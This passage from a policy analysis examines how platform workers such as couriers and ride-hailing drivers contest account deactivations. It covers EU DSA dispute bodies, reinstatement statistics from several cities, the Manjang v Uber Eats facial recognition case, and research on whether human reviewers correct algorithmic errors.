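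Platform workers' rights are better suited than social media users' rights to someone who loses money every day an account is suspended. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to rule, so a courier who had to rely on such a body could lose two months' income while she waited. But if her platform refuses to restore her account after its review, a dispute over one missing order may be too small to take to court.

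A cheap, specialised body for work platforms could fill this gap, but an exact copy of Article 21 probably would not. A platform has little reason to cooperate if it can withhold the file and then ignore the default decision. Seattle gives companies a stronger incentive to hand over records by applying a presumption against those that withhold them. Binding rulings from a private body would raise the objection that they privatise the courts, but a public tribunal such as Australia's Fair Work Commission avoids it.

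Both EU laws let organisations help individuals. Article 86 of the DSA allows non-profits to challenge removals on users' behalf and requires platforms to give these complaints priority. However, EU DisinfoLab's *Trusted de-flaggers* finds that implementation is lacking.

### Whether a platform worker could use the DSA

Most deactivated drivers and couriers probably can't use this procedure. It covers "online platforms", meaning services that store information for their users and make it available to the public, such as social networks with users' posts and marketplaces with sellers' listings. The EU Court of Justice treated the Uber service it examined in 2017 as transport, and the DSA does not regulate transport services.

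An app can fall partly within the definition of an online platform. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) gives the example of Zalando, which counts as an online platform even though it displays its own products beside those of other sellers. A delivery app could similarly be an online platform for the restaurants whose menus it publishes, but not for its couriers.

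The DSA's complaint procedure also covers only restrictions based on information the user provided, which excludes blocks for low ratings or late deliveries. The courier in the invented example might argue that the platform blocked her for entering false information when she marked the order as delivered. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because the platform is really accusing her of theft and never published her entry.

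Even if a dispute body accepted her case on day 10 and took 65 days to decide it, she would lose about 214 hours of work before it ruled on day 75, and the platform would not have to follow the ruling.

A self-employed plumber who advertises on an online marketplace has a better chance. If the marketplace suspends him for putting his phone number in his public profile, it has restricted him because of information he posted, but that is probably not the case if it suspends him because customers complained about his work. The rules on complaints and dispute bodies generally exempt firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, though these firms must still give reasons. The plumber may also have rights as a business user under the Platform-to-Business Regulation.

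The DSA is most useful to people who earn money from what they post, such as YouTubers. It covers decisions to stop their payments as well as suspensions. The Platform Work Directive probably doesn't protect most of them, because they publish videos for an audience rather than carry out tasks at a customer's request. Software alone can therefore cut off their income, and the platform has no fixed deadline for answering their complaint.

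## Does human review correct mistakes?

Human review sometimes restores accounts that a platform wrongly closed, but reviewers also make mistakes. Nobody knows how often either happens. Uber and Lyft did not share recent deactivation figures with Capital & Main for *Striking Back*, and no regulator appears to have reassessed a random sample of deactivations. The evidence comes from surveys of workers, organisations that help them appeal, and a few cases that journalists and lawyers took up.

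### How often workers lose their accounts

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) includes a 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 of whom had lost an account at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said the company eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch sees this as a sign of a high error rate, but that is fewer than 20 people from a non-random sample, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Some of the others may also have done nothing wrong, since over a third of the 40 couldn't work out how to appeal.

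Other surveys produce very different rates. Colorado Politics (2024) cites a 2022 study in which 15% of Denver's ride-hailing drivers reported a deactivation. WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* cites a 2023 survey of 900 drivers in which 40% had lost access within the previous year. Uber said that fewer than 2% of its New York drivers were permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025 (quoted in Khafagy, 2025, *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*).

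These figures could all be accurate. Uber counted only permanent deactivations over six months, while a driver answering a survey may include a two-day block over an expired insurance certificate. Even a low deactivation rate can affect many people. Wishnia calculates in *NYC App-Based Drivers* that a 2% rate among New York's roughly 80,000 active drivers would mean about 1,500 drivers deactivated in half a year.

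### How many get them back

The best records come from Seattle, where an earlier ordinance for ride-hailing drivers created a centre, run by the Drivers Union, to help them challenge deactivations. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) analysed about 1,400 of the centre's cases from July 2021 to January 2023. About 80% of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023, *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*). Reinstatement rates from other cities range from 2% to 90%.

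| Drivers or cases counted | Share reinstated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle drivers with the union's help, 2021–2023 | About 80% | Yoon-Hendricks |
| More than 30,000 deactivated Chicago drivers, January 2019 to July 2026 | About 3.5% | Economic Hardship Reporting Project and Capital & Main |
| 154 New York drivers in a survey who had appealed to Uber | 5% | Khafagy |
| 86 New York drivers in the same survey who had appealed to Lyft | 2% | Wishnia |
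| New York cases opened by the Independent Drivers Guild, 2024 | 90%, by its own count | Khafagy |

The Seattle figure is not an error rate, because over half of the cases concerned minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy submitted instead of the original document. If a driver returns to work after renewing his licence, that doesn't show that the block was wrong. But some of these minor cases were mistakes, such as false findings in background checks. The Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* gives the example of an accident that was not the driver's fault but still appeared on his record.

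The union also represented only drivers who qualified for its help. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a paper about software that calculates drivers' lost wages, mentions this condition in one place but elsewhere states only that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations on appeal. Lyft objected that the Seattle study ignored drivers who asked the company directly for a review. The criticism is fair, but it is unclear whether including those drivers would raise or lower the rate, since some may have solved their problem in a day and others may have given up.

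The conflicting New York figures come from two rival groups. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance collected 341 survey responses from deactivated drivers while campaigning for a law against unfair deactivation. Drivers who had already returned to work had less reason to take part, so the survey probably understates how often appeals succeed. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber has partly funded, opposed the law and says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in 2024.

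The guild's figure is hard to reconcile with Uber's. If Uber permanently deactivates about 1,500 New York drivers every six months, it deactivates about 3,000 a year, fewer than the guild says it brought back. Part of the gap may come from Lyft's drivers and from old cases, which Uber says the guild also submits. Another part is paperwork, as a guild spokesperson told Wishnia that companies often "permanently" deactivate drivers over a late vehicle inspection and reinstate them once the drivers have dealt with it. False accusations by passengers are harder to overturn, though dashcam footage can help.

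Chicago's low rate includes drivers who never appealed, and it may not measure access to the app. Journalists at DePaul University had earlier obtained city records showing that 3.7% of drivers got their chauffeur licences back over five years, according to NBC Chicago. If the newer data also track licences, they could miss drivers whom a platform blocked briefly and then reinstated. Deactivations in the city's records appear to be nearly always final, but that doesn't show how many were justified.

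In the first 14 months of Seattle's current ordinance, the city's Office of Labor Standards received questions from 249 couriers. It helped more than 30 of them regain access to an app and made companies repeat the deactivation process properly in more than 20 cases. These figures don't give a success rate, because some of the couriers may only have wanted information.

The union's help may explain the gap between Seattle's 80% and the New York survey's 5%. The samples are too different to show this, but individual cases make it plausible. Anwar Abdella, who had driven for Uber for nearly ten years, lost his account in September 2022 after two drunk passengers attacked him. The police dropped the case because he was not at fault, but he couldn't get a response from Uber until March 2023, when the centre helped him. Uber reactivated his account that August.

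His wait was unusually long, but the median wait for drivers who were eventually reinstated was still 111 days. In that time, the courier in the invented example would lose about 317 hours of paid work.

### When a person makes the mistake

Uber gave an unusually direct account of human error in June 2026, after a Chicago television station asked about several drivers the company had removed for fraud. Uber had treated valid documents as signs of fraud. One driver, Moises Butron, had uploaded a new driving licence that left out his middle initial because the initial was not on his birth certificate. Another, Valorie Maloney, had a licence in her married name.

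Uber reinstated both drivers after the station passed on their documents, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026). Uber said that detection systems may have flagged the drivers first, but that a human reviewer made the errors. It also said that it deactivates no one without human review. If so, these drivers received the human review that many of the new laws require and were still wrongly deactivated.

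A third driver, Joe Covington, had been trying to get back on Uber since 2022. A month or two before his return, he was still emailing and texting the company without success. His case is less clear, because Uber maintained that his vehicle inspection form had altered dates and said it restored him because he had been banned "under previous policies".

Most of the other drivers whose cases the station sent to Uber also returned to the platform. These cases are not typical, since people with good evidence are more likely to approach a journalist, and Uber had its reputation to consider. But the explanation about the married name was just as clear before the reporter asked, so someone at Uber could have accepted it months earlier.

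### Manjang v Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, started working for Uber Eats in November 2019. The app did not regularly ask him for selfies at first, but it later checked his identity more often, using Microsoft's facial recognition software. In 2021 Uber Eats told him that "after careful consideration" it would remove his account because of "continued mismatches" in his photos, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

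"Careful consideration" suggests that a person had looked at the photos, and Uber said its identity check included "robust human review". Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, helped fund Manjang's case. Its *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* instead describes a failed recognition check followed by an automated process. Uber Eats had not told him it was about to deactivate him, or given him an effective way to challenge the result.

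Manjang brought his case to an employment tribunal in October 2021. He claimed that the checks discriminated against people with darker skin and complained that Uber had denied him a human review, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*. Uber told Silicon UK that automated facial verification "was not the reason" he had temporarily lost access. According to BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024), Uber argued in the tribunal that the cause was a human error unrelated to his race.

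Either a person made the mistake, as Uber's account implies, or no one looked at Manjang's photos properly, as his account implies. Both possibilities are discouraging because this should have been one of the easiest reviews for a platform to do. An employee can compare two photographs in a minute and could have settled any remaining doubt with a video call.

Uber asked the employment tribunal to throw out the claim in *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd*. The judge refused after a hearing in May 2022, and the tribunal largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. By then Manjang was working for Uber Eats again. James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, quoted by the drivers' union ADCU, said Uber had quietly reinstated Manjang after he filed the claim. Uber never fully explained to him how it came to restore his access.

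Uber paid Manjang an undisclosed sum to settle the case in March 2024, eight months before the 17-day final hearing was due to start. So no tribunal decided whether the software was biased or what the "robust human review" had involved.

Microsoft has admitted that its facial recognition worked less well for people from ethnic minorities. Separately, the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain alleged that Uber's check was five times more likely to cause darker-skinned workers to lose their jobs, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system* (2021). If software fails more often for one group, its members will need human review more often, so careless review will harm them most, even if the reviewer isn't prejudiced.

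### Experiments on people who check software

Much of the research on how people use algorithmic advice comes from criminal justice, where software estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The two results are compatible because a judge who agrees with a recommendation may have reached the same view without it.

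The 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen compared people who saw a risk score with people who did not. According to *Man and machine*, those who saw the score made more accurate predictions but did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), however, reports that the score did not improve accuracy. The first account is more specific about who did better than whom and is probably more reliable. Both works report that the score could affect Black and white defendants differently.

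In 2022 Green used such findings to criticize laws that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these laws expect of them, and that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look more acceptable. In his view, an agency should have to show that oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

Newer research is somewhat more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the paperwork in debt cases that courts decide without hearing from the debtor, a task fairly similar to checking a driver's documents. Reviewers correctly identified the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing in 78% of cases when working alone, and in almost 90% with AI help. But when the AI was wrong, reviewers who saw its recommendation tended to do slightly worse than those who worked without it.

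If wrongly blocked workers are more likely to appeal, the software will be wrong more often in appealed cases than in ordinary ones. A tool that improves decisions on average could therefore still mislead the people who review appeals.

These experiments also tend to leave out new evidence, which may be the most useful part of an appeal. Participants usually get much the same file as the algorithm, so they can only weigh the same facts differently, and software is often better at that. A driver whose surname has changed can appeal with a marriage certificate that the software never had, and a reviewer can understand the change without being better than the software at spotting forged licences. But if the reviewer sees only the data behind the original flag, the laboratory results are a good reason to expect little from the review, and it is unsurprising that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal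 described Uber's reviews as barely more than symbolic.

Researchers also know the right answer in most experiments. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that one has to know the correct outcome to tell whether software has misled a reviewer. A platform can phone a licensing office to check whether a licence is genuine, but it may never find out what a driver said to a passenger. More review of a case like that won't necessarily make the decision more accurate.

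### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer first needs evidence from outside the system. Human Rights Watch describes a Texas courier, Lucy M., whom the delivery company Favor accused of not completing an order. She sent pictures and location data showing that she had, and Favor restored her account a week later. She could do this only because she knew what the accusation was. In June 2025 Uber began telling drivers in the app when a rider has complained about them and letting them respond. The app might tell a driver that a rider reported inappropriate personal questions on a particular date. A driver who carried twenty people that day will find this hard to answer, but it is better than learning about the complaint after losing the account.

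It probably also helps if reviewers read the worker's evidence and note a provisional view before they see the software's output, such as a fraud score. That would keep the output from shaping their first impression. None of the experiments above tested this on deactivations.

A careful review takes time. The Drivers Union in Washington State interviews each driver for up to an hour and then asks the company why it acted. Uber told a reporter that it resolves 99% of appeals within three days, according to WageIndicator, but one courier's appeal took several months. A quick answer is valuable to someone without income, but the 99% figure doesn't show how long a reviewer spends on each case or how many appeals succeed.

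Human review can correct a mistake only if the reviewer is able to reverse the decision. According to Human Rights Watch, American platform workers generally have to appeal through the app or by email to call centre staff who have little authority to reverse decisions.

The reviewer should also not be the person who made the original decision, since she would have to admit her own mistake. Lyft says that a different member of its safety team handles a driver's request for review. That helps, but colleagues who work under the same manager and instructions may make the same mistake. In the Chicago cases, a second reviewer with the same checklist might also have mistaken a missing initial for a sign of forgery and rejected the licence again. A neutral outsider, like the one on Washington State's appeal panels, is less likely to share the company's habits. Most cases there settle before they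 reach a panel, and the risk of losing at one presumably encourages companies to check the file more carefully.

There is less direct evidence that reviewers need protection from punishment for overruling the system, but their incentives are a strong reason to think they do. If a reviewer reinstates a driver who later assaults a passenger, the company will hear about it, but if she wrongly rejects an honest driver's appeal, probably nobody there will find out. A reviewer who worries about her job will therefore reject doubtful appeals, even if no manager tells her to. The company could counter this by checking a sample of her rejections as carefully as it checks her reinstatements.

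### Cost, delay and bias

Reviews like this would be a small expense for a company of Foodinho's size. Its 2022 figures for Italy show about 17 deactivations and almost 150 temporary blocks a day. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each deactivation and five minutes on each block, the work would take roughly 147 hours a week, or fewer than four full-time employees for some 36,500 riders. The expense would still be small after allowing for sick leave, training and night shifts.

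Software can reduce the clerical work. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues found that their tool could let the Drivers Union prepare a report on a driver's lost wages in two minutes instead of two or three hours. The union's lawyers no longer had to copy weekly earnings from screenshots into a spreadsheet, though they still had to argue the case.

The worker bears almost all the harm from a wrong deactivation. *Driven Out By AI*, a report by the Action Center on Race and the Economy, is based on a survey of 727 American drivers who had lost their accounts in the previous five years. Close to two-thirds had fallen behind on bills, and 14% faced losing their homes, according to Futurism. The group campaigns against Uber's deactivation practices, and the drivers hurt most by deactivation may have been the most likely to respond. Even if the true shares were half as large, avoiding a wrong deactivation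 would easily justify half an hour of an employee's time.

Delay is a more serious objection if a dangerous driver keeps working during the review, but staff on duty can suspend the driver first and review the case later. If a median of 111 days passes before drivers return to work, the time a reviewer spends reading the case is a tiny part of that delay.

Human reviewers can also be prejudiced. *Man and machine* describes research in which Black defendants received longer sentences when judges departed from an algorithm's recommendation, which may reflect the judges' own bias. A reviewer deciding whether to believe a driver's story could be similarly biased. But the paper also cites a 2025 study in which some judges did better than the algorithm, so the effect of human discretion depends partly on who exercises it.

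Full automation would not remove the bias, because many cases begin with a customer's complaint, which may itself be biased. In the Seattle study, drivers of colour and white drivers lost their accounts at similar rates, but drivers of colour got them back more often. The researchers concluded that companies had deactivated drivers of colour more often over problems that could be resolved. If they are right, the appeals corrected some of the original unfairness.

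Platforms could also make reviewers fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions alone, with an AI's advice, and with advice plus an explanation of how fair the AI was. The explanations made the decisions fairer. More simply, a platform could also hide the worker's name and photo from the reviewer when they are irrelevant. That would work for a dispute about a missing meal, but not for a failed selfie check, where the reviewer has to look at the courier's face.
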